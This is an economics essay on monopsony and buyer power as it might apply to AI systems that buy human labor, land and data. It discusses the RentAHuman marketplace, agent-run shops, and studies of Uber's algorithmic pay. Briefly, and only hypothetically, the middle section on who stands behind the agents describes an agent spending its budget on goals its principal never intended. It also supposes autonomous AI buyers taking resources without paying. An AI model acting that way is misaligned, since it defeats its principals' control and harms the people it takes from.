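# Monopsony, buyer cartels and the price of human labor and land sold to AI systems

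## What do humans sell to AI systems, and what limits the price?

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. They also use the word more loosely for a buyer's power to cut the price it pays without losing all of its sellers. The usual examples are employers. The only hospital in a small town, for instance, can pay nurses less than it could if a second one opened nearby. In theory, the same reasoning applies to AI systems that buy things from people.

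People may one day earn much of their living by selling labor, land, energy and data to AI systems. One claim is that the price will depend on whether these systems compete. If several want the same workers or fields, they would bid the price up toward what those workers or fields are worth to them. If there is only one system, or if several form a cartel (an agreement, open or tacit, not to bid against each other), the price would fall toward the least that people will accept, which may be too little to live on.

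Both halves are standard economics. It is much less clear whether AI systems would behave like the firms economists have studied, and whether what people can sell would be worth enough for rival bids to help them.

### The highest and the lowest price

Any price that two parties freely agree to lies between two limits. The ceiling is the value to the buyer, which is what one more hour of work or one more acre contributes to the buyer's revenue or other goals. A buyer who knows that value will not pay more. The floor is the seller's reservation value, the lowest price the seller will accept. It depends on the seller's outside option, which is what the seller gets by refusing.

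Call the value to the buyer *v*, the reservation value *r* and the price *p*. If *r* is higher than *v*, there is no sale. Otherwise the sale creates a gain of *v* − *r*, and the price divides it:

*p* = *r* + *s* × (*v* − *r*)

Here *s* is the seller's share of the gain, between 0 and 1. Buyer power pushes *s* toward 0, and competition among buyers pushes the price toward *v*.

The price is limited by what the labor or land is worth to the buyer and by the seller's best alternative, not by what the seller needs. Suppose a day of one worker's labor is worth $200 to a single buyer. Her subsistence, the income she needs to stay alive and able to work at current prices, is $60 a day for food, housing and energy. She also has a job elsewhere that pays $110 a day, and she finds the two jobs equally pleasant. Her floor is therefore $110, so even a buyer with all the bargaining power has to pay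 her nearly twice her subsistence.

Now the other job disappears, and the most she can earn on her own is $25 a day from odd jobs, so her floor drops to $25. An offer of $26 leaves her $34 short of what she needs, but refusing it leaves her $35 short, so she takes it and covers the gap from savings or relatives, or goes without. The gain from the sale is now $175, and she has to capture a fifth of it ($35) to reach $60. If the state instead paid her $80 a day for as long as she had no job, her floor would be $80, above subsistence, and the buyer would have to offer more than that. Only her outside option differs across the three cases, while her work, her needs and the value of her work to the buyer stay the same.

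A rival buyer also improves the seller's outside option. If a second buyer values her day at $180, she can refuse the first buyer and sell to the second, so the first cannot expect to buy her day for much less than $180. A cartel between the two buyers removes that alternative and returns her outside option to $25.

The ceiling can also lie below subsistence, which is a problem for the optimistic half of the claim. If a robot does the same day's work for $40, no buyer has a reason to pay a person more than that, however many buyers there are. Rival bids can raise the price only as far as the ceiling.

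### Labor, land, energy and data

Labor here mostly means work that needs a body, a legal identity or a human opinion, since AI systems can do much of the rest themselves. Land includes buildings as well as sites for data centers and factories. Energy is mostly electricity, and the seller might own a power plant or a few solar panels. Data covers recordings, writing, measurements and records of how people behave. A single job can combine these. Some people who find work through the website described below are paid to film an ordinary hour of their lives, which is both labor and a sale of data.

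One difference between labor and land matters a good deal for prices. People sell labor by the hour or the month, so a worker who takes a bad offer today can take a better one next week if her outside option improves. An owner often sells land once. Whatever buyer power existed on the day of the sale is then fixed in the price for good, and after the money runs out the owner has no second field to sell. (A lease is closer to labor in this respect.)

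### RentAHuman

The nearest thing to such a market today is RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on February 1, 2026. A developer connects the site to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent can search for people by location, skill and hourly rate and message one of them, or it can post a task (a "bounty") and choose from the applicants. The buyer's money stays in escrow until the buyer approves proof of the work, usually a photo. Humans can also post tasks. Early jobs included dog walking and describing the taste and texture of a fried egg roll, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026).

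People signed up far faster than work appeared. Within two weeks the company reported 539,000 registered workers. On February 20, for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public listing, 303 in all, 168 of them still open. Some listings were for hundreds of people to do the same tiny job, such as following a social media account, so the 303 listings offered 12,049 places. That comes to about 45 registered workers for each place and nearly 1,800 for each listing. In March Becher gave the numbers as 590,000 workers and 11,300 active bounties, though the second figure probably counts places too, because in February the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", the same as the number of places in the 303 listings. By early December the count on the company's front page, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, had passed 787,000 profiles.

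Offers in February ran from $1 to $1,000 per worker, excluding two joke listings of about $1 million each. The median was $25, and 37.5% of listings offered less than $10. Most were flat fees that don't convert into an hourly wage, but *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two jobs that do. Someone in Budapest earned $70 for holding a sign in a square for two hours, or $35 an hour. Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, or €54 an hour excluding travel time.

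Workers also publish an hourly rate, so every buyer can learn something about their reservation value. A low rate did not guarantee work. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, cut the rate to $5 an hour and still heard nothing from the agents.

It is hard to tell how much of the posted work led to payment. In March, Tani said more than 5,500 jobs had been finished, which is fewer than one for every hundred people registered. The public listings offer little to check this founder's figure against. Of the 303 listings in February, 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those showed no worker in any of their places, so a buyer can apparently close a task without hiring anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar give two inconsistent totals for filled places, but on either total, fewer than 3% of the places had a worker. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later audit, covered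 779 listings from the end of May and found that buyers had already cancelled 404 of them. The founders do not appear to have published the total paid to workers.

The evidence that buyer power explains the $25 median is poor. The 779 listings in May appeared under 469 different display names. One person can use several names, and several people can share one, but nothing suggests a dominant buyer. A simpler explanation for the low offers is that hundreds of thousands of people wanted the work and there was very little of it. If anyone on RentAHuman has market power, it is more likely the company, which takes a cut of each payout and has hardly any competition. YeckehZaare also searched two similar marketplaces in May and found one listing on the first and none on the second.

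### Who stands behind the agents

Most of the site's buyers are people, although its slogan is about AI systems that hire people. In February, 204 of the 303 listings came through the ordinary web page. The other 99, about a third, came through channels meant for software, and their share fell to about a quarter after the launch week. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the third as a lower bound because a bot can also use a web browser. But it is a lower bound only on posting by software, and a person may well have decided what the software posted. In May, 676 of the 779 listings were labeled "human", 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other". Nobody outside the company can verify these labels, and the 72 came from only 20 display names. An artist named Peter Weiler paid for the sign in Budapest that read "An AI hired me for this job". Liteplo told Pérez Colomé in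 October that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

When an agent does post the task, it usually acts for a company or developer who connected it to the site. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer who signed up as a worker points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the contract has to belong to the developer, the account owner or perhaps the platform.

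It helps to keep three kinds of buyer apart, because people tend to run them together under the phrase "AI hires humans".

The first kind of buyer is a company that buys what it needs to develop or run its AI, such as an AI developer that pays people to write training examples or leases land for a data center. Human managers decide what to buy and at what price. This kind of buying almost certainly accounts for nearly all the money that AI now brings to human sellers.

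The second is an agent that buys for a human principal, as on RentAHuman. Andon Labs, which has gone further than most, leased a café in Stockholm and then handed it, with a budget, to an agent named Mona, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) recounts. At the company's shop in San Francisco, another agent, Luna, manages human staff. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, although the news that spread in August 2026 was that Luna had dismissed the worker. Luna had also forgotten the lateness policy it wrote, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Such an agent may bargain with the seller, but it spends the principal's money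 for the principal's purposes, and the principal keeps whatever it saves.

The third is an AI system that buys for its own ends, with resources it controls. Only this buyer fits the claim in full, and it is hypothetical. It could come about in at least two ways. The first is gradual. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare setting an AI's goals to writing a contract, which can never cover every case. Developers therefore cannot be sure what an agent is really pursuing, and an agent with a budget might start to spend it on something its principal never wanted. The second is legal. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaces its workers with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and buys back all of its own stock, so that it has no owner. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this.

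On price, the third case differs from the others mainly in the most the buyer would pay. A company values labor by the revenue it brings in, and that revenue ultimately comes from people who want things. An AI system with its own ends values labor by what it adds to those ends, and people might be of little use for them. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for humans or copies of itself. If some machines multiply faster than the rest and nobody can reliably tell them apart, the faster ones take over, all economic activity becomes AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is extreme, but it shows that a working price system does not by itself keep an economy producing what people want.

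### Paying and taking

The price has a floor and a ceiling only if the seller is free to refuse. If a buyer can take a field without the owner's consent, the owner's outside option offers no protection, and the price can be zero. The claim about rival buyers and cartels therefore assumes that AI buyers pay for what they take rather than seize it. Courts and police make that a fair assumption for companies and for agents with human principals. Whether it holds for an AI system that acts on its own account is an open question, and the answer may depend on whether such systems are rivals or united.

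The assumption already fails in small ways. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* reports that one of its two authors, to see what a worker goes through, applied for a task on RentAHuman, followed an Instagram page as the task required, and sent in a screenshot. The buyer never accepted the application and never paid. This was a single trial with very little at stake. Escrow did not help because the obligation to pay starts only when the buyer accepts a worker, and this buyer got what it wanted without doing so.

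## What does a single buyer pay?

A single buyer can pay each seller the least they would accept only if it knows each seller's minimum and can make each a different offer. Most employers can do neither. They advertise a wage and pay it to whoever takes the job, and the theory of monopsony starts from such an employer.

The British economist Joan Robinson published the theory of monopsony in 1933 in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition*. According to *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026), the classicist B. L. Hallward suggested the word, whose Greek roots literally mean a single buyer of fish relish.

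### One wage for everyone

In a hypothetical town with only one employer, workers are ranked by the lowest hourly wage each would accept, from lowest to highest. The *L*-th worker would accept 10 + 0.1*L* dollars, so the 100th would work for $20, the 200th for $30 and the 400th for $50. Each worker is worth $50 an hour to the employer, which has to pay all its workers the same wage.

Say the employer already has 100 workers at $20 an hour. To hire the 101st, it must offer $20.10 and raise the other 100 by 10 cents each, which comes to $10. The new worker earns $20.10 an hour but adds $30.10 to the wage bill. The employer still gains from this, so it keeps hiring. By the 200th worker, the wage is $30 and the raise for the other 199 costs almost $20, so the employer stops hiring when one more worker adds about $50 to the wage bill.

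If many employers competed fully for the same people, the wage would rise to $50 and 400 people would have jobs. Each worker gains the difference between the wage and the least they would accept, and these gains would total $8,000 an hour. With a single employer, workers gain $2,000 and the employer gains $4,000. The remaining $2,000 is lost because the employer does not hire another 200 people who would work for less than the $50 their work is worth.

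That last figure may overstate the loss to society. If those 200 people work for other employers who also underpay them, their work there may be worth more than the wage that sets their floor. Kline (2025) warns in *Labor Market Monopsony* that hiring workers away from such jobs can destroy value.

This employer might even complain of a labor shortage. It earns $20 an hour on each worker and would happily hire more at $30. But raising the wage to $31 would attract only ten more workers and cut its profit from $4,000 an hour to $3,990. Kline offers this as one explanation for labor shortages, which employers of nurses and teachers have reported for decades.

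The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let η be the supply elasticity facing the buyer, the percentage of its sellers it loses when it alone cuts its price by 1%. A buyer that wants 1% more workers has to raise the wage by 1/η percent, so an extra worker costs the wage *w* plus *w*/η in raises for the others. The buyer hires until that sum equals *v*, the value of a worker to the buyer, and therefore pays

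*w* = *v* × η / (1 + η)

In the town, cutting the $30 wage by 1% (30 cents) would lose the buyer three of its 200 workers, or 1.5%. So η is 1.5, and the rule gives a wage of 50 × 1.5 / 2.5 = $30. The markdown, the share of their value that workers do not receive, is 1 / (1 + η), here 40%. With an η of 10 it would be 9%, and Caldwell and colleagues count a buyer's power as meaningful when η is below about 10. The elasticity can vary with the wage (in this town it is 2 at $20 and 1.25 at $50), so the η in the rule must be the one at the wage the buyer ends up paying.

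When the supply line is straight, as it is here, the wage is halfway between the most willing worker's floor ($10) and the work's value to the buyer ($50). A better outside option therefore raises the wage by only half as much as it raises workers' floors. If a new state benefit raises everyone's floor by $10, the wage rises by $5, to $35, and the employer hires 150 people instead of 200. The employer also passes on only half of any increase in the work's value.

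Most of the workers hired in this town still get more than the lowest wage they would accept. The 200th gets exactly their minimum of $30, while the most willing worker gets almost $20 more than theirs. They get more only because workers' minimums differ. If all 400 would accept $10, the employer could hire everyone at that wage. The rule breaks down in that case because it assumes that a higher wage attracts more workers. If AI systems come to do most other work, people's alternatives might become more alike as well as worse. A buyer posting one price could then take almost the whole gain without knowing anything about any individual.

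The rule also assumes that the wage serves only to attract workers. An employer that can't watch its staff closely may pay more than the rule implies, so that people have something to lose if they slack off. An employer may also pay more to attract better applicants. Software that recorded every minute of a job would probably weaken the first reason.

A legal minimum wage changes the calculation more directly. With a $40 minimum, hiring one more person no longer means a raise for the rest, because everyone already earns $40. The employer hires all 300 people willing to work at that wage. Employment and pay both rise, and workers' gains increase from $2,000 to $4,500. Robinson made the classic version of this argument for minimum wages in her book.

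### Buyer power without a single buyer

The rule also applies to a buyer with competitors, as long as η is low. Robinson traced exploitation to a supply of labor "imperfectly elastic to the unit of control", a phrase Caldwell and colleagues quote. They group the causes of a low η into three categories: few buyers, workers' attachment to particular jobs, and the difficulty of job search.

A lone buyer that cuts its wage loses only people who would rather not work at all, or who can move away or work at home. With several buyers, some people also leave for a rival, so η is higher.

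Attachment matters because jobs are not interchangeable. One worker lives five minutes from work, another likes the hours, and a third gets on with the manager. None of them will quit over a 1% pay cut, even if a dozen other employers are hiring nearby. Two studies cited by Caldwell and colleagues suggest that these differences between jobs are the largest source of employers' power. By the same logic, a very large employer may have little power if its workers see other jobs as good substitutes.

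Difficulty finding jobs has a similar effect. People know about only a few of the jobs they could get, and they often hear of them from friends or former colleagues. A worker who knows of just one offer in effect faces a single buyer, even in a city with thousands of firms. The same employer can have more power over some people than over others. For example, where managers are less likely to call back Black applicants, those applicants have fewer offers to choose from, even if their preferences are the same as everyone else's.

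Evidence from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, suggests that the internet, or software that compares every open offer on a worker's behalf, may not end this. Researchers randomly varied the pay they offered individual workers there, and acceptance barely responded, although workers on such a site can easily find other tasks. Kline reads the result as a sign that people's outside options differ widely. Better search tools might still raise η, but they can't add buyers to the market.

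### A different wage for each worker

If the employer in the town learns the lowest wage each worker will accept, it can pay each one exactly that, or a cent more. Economists call this first-degree wage discrimination. Hiring the 201st worker no longer requires raising pay for the other 200, so the employer hires all 400 people whose work is worth at least their wage and captures the whole $8,000.

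The buyer's profit has doubled, rising by $4,000. Half of the increase is money that the first 200 workers used to receive above their floors. The other half is profit on the 200 people it previously turned away, who now have jobs but are no better off than they were without them. This is as efficient as full competition, since everyone whose work is worth more than it costs is working, but workers get none of the gain.

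Real buyers would know something about each seller but not everything. Kline analyzes a buyer that announces a maximum wage, then settles with each worker on a wage between that maximum and the worker's floor. If the buyer in the town can push each wage two-thirds of the way from the maximum down to the floor, its most profitable maximum is $40. It hires 300 people and pays them between $20 and $40.

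| Hourly results in the town | Workers hired | Range of wages | Average wage | Workers' gain | Buyer's gain | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | 400 | $50 | $50 | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| One posted wage | 200 | $30 | $30 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Partly personalized | 300 | $20–$40 | $30 | $1,500 | $6,000 | $500 |
| Fully personalized | 400 | $10–$50 | $30 | $0 | $8,000 | $0 |

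The average wage is $30 in all three cases with a single buyer, even though workers gain $2,000 in one and nothing in another. The averages match exactly only because the supply line is straight. Still, a regulator could watch average pay for years and miss a buyer that was learning to personalize its offers. The signs would be a wider spread of pay for the same work and a fall in pay for the workers willing to accept the least.

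The pessimistic claim that a united AI buyer would pay everyone the least they will accept therefore describes the last row of the table, which requires a buyer with both market power and detailed knowledge of individuals. An AI system might well have more of that knowledge than any employer has had.

### How close do real buyers come?

Ride-hailing companies are well placed to try. Uber makes a full-time driver thousands of offers and sees which ones they turn down, a record its rivals do not have. Buchholz (2024), in a discussion of *Driving the Drivers*, lists this kind of repeated observation first among the special sources of platforms' market power.

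Until 2022, Uber paid its American drivers a fixed rate per mile and per minute. That year it moved drivers in 31 states to "upfront pricing", under which an algorithm sets the pay for each trip and the driver sees the figure before accepting. Kala (2026), in the preliminary draft *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, compares those states with 15 that kept the fixed rates, using 1.9 million trips by 647 drivers. The test uses drivers' rejection rates, because a driver who turns down many offers presumably requires higher pay. If Uber tailors its offers to the lowest pay each driver will accept, the new system should do the most harm to drivers who reject the fewest offers.

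Kala finds this pattern. Base pay (before bonuses, tips and surge payments) fell by an estimated $1.27 a trip for a driver who never rejects an offer. The cut was 11 cents smaller for each ten percentage points of offers a driver rejected, so the average driver, whose base pay was around $16, lost about $1 a trip. The spread of pay between drivers widened in the states that switched and stayed much the same in the others. Passengers paid $2.88 less per trip, drivers waited 1.7 minutes less between trips, and choosier drivers joined. These results fit a buyer moving down the table from a posted wage toward personalized ones.

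The evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. Kala estimates an average cut of 76 cents across all drivers, but the standard error is 63 cents, too large to rule out no effect. Another method gives a cut of 69 cents. The rejection-rate result is also imprecise, with a standard error more than half the size of the estimate.

Upfront pricing also changed what drivers know, not only how Uber sets pay. Under the rate card, drivers accepted trips without seeing the fare or the destination. Now they see both, so choosy drivers can turn down badly paid trips. Even if Uber made everyone identical offers, choosy drivers' pay per trip would rise relative to other drivers', and the spread between drivers would widen. Telling this effect apart from differences in Uber's offers requires data on the offers drivers rejected, which Kala does not have.

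Even at face value, the effect is small. The estimated difference between a driver who rejects no offers and one who rejects half of them is 54 cents a trip, about 3% of base pay. The true differences could be larger, because the rejection rate is a crude measure of the lowest pay a driver will accept, but there is no evidence here that Uber pays each driver only that minimum.

Uber denies personalizing pay. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) says that dynamic pricing relies on "aggregated, anonymized trip patterns" and on conditions such as time, distance and demand. When drivers suggested in a survey report that Uber personalizes or manipulates fares, the company rejected the claim, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber’s Black Box Fare System*. Outsiders can't check these denials without seeing the offers.

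In Britain, Uber replaced fixed rates with dynamic pricing in 2023. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used data-protection law to obtain Uber's records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. Of the 114 drivers with data for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Average pay per hour logged in to the app fell 14% after inflation, from £22.20 to £19.06. Pay per hour spent on trips and driving to pickups fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer unpaid waiting, which a growing number of drivers or weak demand could also explain. The drivers had volunteered through a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more complaints than most. Binns and colleagues say their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay.

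They also found that Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, while the mean stayed at 25%. In the United States the share rose from 32% to 42% by late 2024, according to a Columbia University report by Len Sherman that Newser's *Uber's Algorithm Shift* summarizes. These figures don't show whether Uber increased its share by paying drivers less or by charging passengers more, or whether it treats some drivers differently from others.

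A platform can also pay people differently without quoting them different prices. *Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024) studied a large ride-hailing company in Asia whose software gave better trips to drivers who worked long hours, especially long unbroken stretches at midday or late at night. The favored drivers earned 8% more per hour. An earlier abstract of the work, in the American Economic Association's *Monopsony and Labor Markets* (2024), called this algorithmic wage-setting. The later version calls it algorithmic assignment, which seems more accurate. The company was paying for long hours, and nobody has shown that it was estimating how little each driver would accept. A driver with few alternatives who worked long shifts would have earned more under the scheme.

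In the model that Chen and colleagues fitted to the data, removing the preference would cut the company's revenue by 12% in the short run and the total gain to everyone by 7%. Over a longer period, higher fares would make up for nearly all of that loss, and another 10% of drivers would switch to flexible schedules.

Outside ride-hailing, the best evidence suggests that firms don't personalize their offers. In another abstract from the same American Economic Association session, Roussille and Scuderi tested several models of how firms set pay on an American job-search site for well-paid workers. They could see both the firms' bids and the offers each worker had to choose from. They rejected models in which firms tailor offers to each worker's outside options. A simpler model, in which firms pay nearly all workers the same fraction of their value to the firm, fit the data better. These firms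 were bidding for people with good alternatives, so the result may not apply to a buyer with a long record of each seller's behavior.

### How sellers can keep their price up

If a buyer learns from which offers sellers accept, sellers can try to mislead it by refusing good ones. Suppose a worker who would accept as little as $10 for an hour's work is offered $20. If she accepts, she gains $10 today, but the buyer learns that she will work for $20 or less and offers her $12 next week. If she accepts that too, she gains $12 over the two weeks. If she refuses the first offer, she gains nothing today, but the buyer may infer that her minimum is above $20 and offer $30 next week, which would gain her $20.

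In Kala's two-period model of this idea, a driver with a low floor has a reason to imitate one with a high floor by rejecting some early offers, and drivers who think only about today's pay earn less on average. In February 2024, Lyft, Uber's main American rival, began to guarantee drivers a minimum share of what riders pay and to show estimated earnings before each trip. In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) found signs that the added transparency made drivers more strategic, which hints that some drivers do think ahead.

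Refusing an offer means giving up income now, though, and the people who most need protection are least able to do that. A worker who needs the money for food this week can't turn down $20 in the hope of $30 later. Waiting for a better offer also takes time. In the British data, the drivers whose hourly pay held up or rose after dynamic pricing had accepted slightly more offers than the rest. That is compatible with Kala's result, because a driver who rejects offers can earn more per trip but less per hour. Some drivers also suspected that the app sent them less work after a refusal. Uber says that drivers can decline any offer without penalty.

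Sellers who hide information can raise their own price and also change the buyer's best strategy. Personalized offers benefited the buyer in the partly personalized case above, where workers were naive and the buyer learned their floors once it met them. Kline also describes a model in which each side privately sets a limit and walks away if the other won't meet it. Workers then ask for more than their true minimum. Some deals that would have benefited both sides fail, but the workers who do get hired earn more. Under certain assumptions about how floors and values vary, the buyer in this model does best by posting a single take-it-or-leave-it wage and refusing to bargain, so personalized offers may not benefit a buyer that can't learn workers' floors.

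Workers who publish an hourly rate, as they do on RentAHuman, give up part of this advantage before bargaining starts. Privacy law might restore some of it. In September 2026, Uber drivers in Europe launched a class action alleging that the company's pay-setting system broke privacy laws and lowered their earnings, as Booth (2026) reports in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

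If the workers in the town knew they were worth $50 and could all commit to refusing anything less, the employer would have to pay $50. One worker's threat to refuse would not be credible. Kline thinks such a commitment would need centralized bargaining or strong shared norms about pay.

A norm of equal pay instead pushes the buyer from personalized wages back toward a single wage. In the town, that would return a combined $2,000 an hour to the 200 workers with the lowest floors. The other 200 would lose their jobs, though in the model they would be no worse off, because they were earning only what they could get elsewhere. Employers have their own reasons to respect the norm, since unequal pay for similar work can hurt morale and output. Large firms seldom practice it openly, and Kline cites an argument that many of them outsource jobs partly to avoid having people on very different wages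 in the same firm.

The law only partly supports this norm. In the United States, employers may not pay women less than men for the same work, and other statutes forbid unjustified pay gaps based on race, national origin, age or disability. None of these laws plainly forbids paying people less because they are desperate. They also protect employees, whereas Uber treats its American drivers as independent contractors. Dubal (2023), whose article *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* gave the practice its name, argues that it violates the spirit of equal-pay laws and long-standing precedent on fair wages.

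Making pay public can help enforce equal pay, but it can also lower wages. When workers can see what their colleagues earn, a raise for one leads the others to ask for the same, so each raise costs the employer more and the employer bargains harder. Kline reports evidence from the economists Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson that pay transparency laws did lower wages. Transparency helps the workers who would have settled for the least, at the expense of those who would have bargained well.

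An AI buyer that hires strangers one task at a time would face little of this pressure. The workers might never meet, and they could not resent pay differences they had no way of seeing.

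## How far below their value are workers paid today?

Most estimates of η, the supply elasticity facing an employer, are between 1 and 4. The median is around 2, according to the survey by Caldwell and colleagues. An employer with an η of 2 would lose about a fifth of its staff if it cut wages by 10%, whereas one in a perfectly competitive market would lose everyone.

Under the simple rule for a posted wage, an η of 2 means a markdown of a third, so a worker whose hour is worth $60 earns $40.

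| Elasticity (η) | Worker gets, per $1 of value | Employer keeps, per $1 of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 cents | $10.00 |
| 1 | 50 cents | $1.00 |
| 2 | 67 cents | 50 cents |
| 4 | 80 cents | 25 cents |
| 10 | 91 cents | 10 cents |

Caldwell and colleagues warn against this conversion, though. The elasticity describes the power an employer has, which may differ from the power it uses, as measured by the markdown. The rule connects the two only if the supply of workers is the employer's only constraint and the wage is its only tool. An employer bound by a high minimum wage may pay workers their full value even though few of them would leave over a pay cut. If the law were repealed, it could use its power to pay them less.

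Or suppose an employer with an η of 2 finds that people paid $40 an hour don't try very hard, so it pays them $50. The markdown is now 17%, and anyone who used the rule to work backward from it would conclude that η is 5, even though the workers' alternatives haven't changed. Caldwell and colleagues also show that the need to motivate staff can widen or narrow the gap between pay and value, so the inferred η can be too low or too high.

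### Measuring it on a website, in factories and in the Gulf

The most direct way to measure η is to offer people different pay at random and see who accepts. Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, reanalyzed five experiments that did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks. They also used machine learning on a large set of ordinary task listings to compare tasks that were alike in everything but pay. Both methods gave an η of around 0.1, which means that an employer who cut the pay for a task by 10% would lose only about 1% of the workers.

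Taken literally, the rule then implies that a task paying 10 cents is worth $1.10 to the buyer, which is hard to believe across a whole website. Many of the buyers are probably not maximizing profit. Some are academics who pay a customary rate, and a person who posts one small survey has little chance to learn how workers respond to pay. The elasticity for a five-minute task also differs from the elasticity for a job, because a worker can do a badly paid task and then move on to a better one. The study is good evidence that buyers on the site could pay less and keep nearly all of their workers, but much weaker evidence about what the work is worth.

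Production data can measure the markdown directly, without using η. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) does this with administrative records of American manufacturing plants, comparing what an input adds to output with what the plant spends on it. Suppose 1% more labor would raise a plant's output by 0.3%, but wages are only 15% of its revenue. The ratio for labor is then 0.30/0.15, or 2. Part of that gap may come from the plant's power over its customers, since a plant that charges high prices will seem to underpay for everything it buys. Comparing labor with materials removes that part. If 1% more materials would raise output by 0.6% and materials take 45% of revenue, their ratio is 1.33. Dividing 2 by 1.33 leaves 1.5, the part specific to labor.

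The average ratio in the study was 1.53, so workers received about 65 cents of each extra dollar they brought in, a markdown of 35%. By the rule, that corresponds to an η of 1.9, close to the median in the survey. The agreement is encouraging but might be partly luck, because the method counts any gap specific to labor as buyer power, including one caused by the cost of hiring and training people. If plants also underpay their suppliers of materials, the method understates the markdown on labor.

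The third study uses a change in the law of the United Arab Emirates. Migrant workers there used to need their employer's written permission to change employers when their contract ended. Without it, they generally had to leave the country. In 2011 the government dropped this requirement. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, linked government contract records to payroll data and compared workers whose contracts ended before and after the change.

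Earnings rose by roughly 10% for workers whose contracts ended under the new rules. More of them switched employers, but more also stayed with the one they had, because far fewer left the country. As the theory of buyer power predicts, employers raised pay to keep workers who could now move to another employer, and some who would have gone home at the old wage stayed.

After the reform, employers recruited fewer new migrants and paid them less, presumably because a recruit who can leave after one contract is worth less to the employer. Some of current workers' gain came at the expense of future workers, which a study of current workers alone would have missed.

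### Are the estimates believable?

Estimates depend heavily on the method. Experiments and other studies that start from a change in pay tend to find low elasticities, while studies that start from a change in demand for a firm's products find higher ones. For example, if demand rises and a firm's workforce grows by 10% while its wages rise by 2%, η appears to be 5. But the firm may have grown by advertising harder for staff or offering better hours. Caldwell and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the difference. If they are right, some of the high estimates understate employers' power.

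In *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (2021), Sokolova and Sorensen gathered 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found the same split between methods. They also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it makes employers look more powerful. Researchers tend to discard negative elasticity estimates, which make no economic sense because they imply that a pay cut attracts workers. But when the true elasticity is low, some estimates will be negative by chance, and dropping them pushes the published average up.

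A more serious problem is that the implied profits look too large. With an η of 2, an employer would keep 50 cents for every dollar it paid in wages. Firms have other costs to cover from that money, but Kline still finds the profits implied by many estimates implausible and proposes two ways to resolve this.

The elasticity of labor supply to a firm, η, varies with the wage. Studies often estimate an average η over a range of wages, but the markdown depends on η at the wage the firm pays. If η at that wage were 6 rather than 2, the markdown would be 14% rather than 33%.

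The other is the cost of hiring. Suppose an employer spends $10,000 to find and train a worker who then stays for 1,000 hours. That is $10 an hour, or half the $20 gap between a $60 value and a $40 wage. The worker still receives only two-thirds of what they add, but the employer's profit is half what the table implies. If hiring costs explain much of the gap, workers could not win all of it back by bargaining harder, since some of the money has already been spent.

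*The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) cites an argument by Bloesch, Larsen and Yding that recruiting costs give firms buyer power only in the short run. Given enough time, a firm could hire as many people as it wanted at the going wage. If so, firms would have little lasting buyer power of the kind in the table. That is hard to reconcile with the manufacturing markdowns, unless those mostly measure something other than buyer power.

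Minimum wages pose another puzzle. In the simple theory, a moderate minimum wage makes an employer with buyer power hire more people, so it should produce more and, if anything, charge less. Studies of fast food fit the theory in finding almost no job losses, but they also find clear price increases. Kline suggests that better-paid staff may give better service, which customers will pay for. Restaurants may also use the wage increase as an occasion to raise prices they would have raised anyway.

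Employers may also have power over pay that they choose not to use. A manager who cuts pay because staff have nowhere else to go risks resentment and poor work. This may partly explain why workers can receive a fairly large share of income even when elasticities are low. Caldwell and colleagues treat fairness as one of several constraints on pay, but there is no agreed estimate of how much fairness protects workers.

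There is more disagreement about policy than about the estimates. The U.S. Treasury's *State of Labor Market Competition 2022* argued that employers' power holds down wages and that the government should act against it. A reply from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called many of the studies unconvincing, described the markdowns in newer research as relatively small, and warned that intervention could eliminate arrangements workers value. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp supports using antitrust law to protect workers, but points out in *Antitrust and Worker Welfare* (2026) that blocking a merger that would have raised output by 10% also prevents a roughly 10% increase in jobs.

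The Cato article is right that a markdown does not by itself justify any particular remedy. But a markdown of 35%, or even 20%, is significant for the worker. Critics would do better to argue that the gap pays for hiring and other costs.

### Does technology make workers easier to replace?

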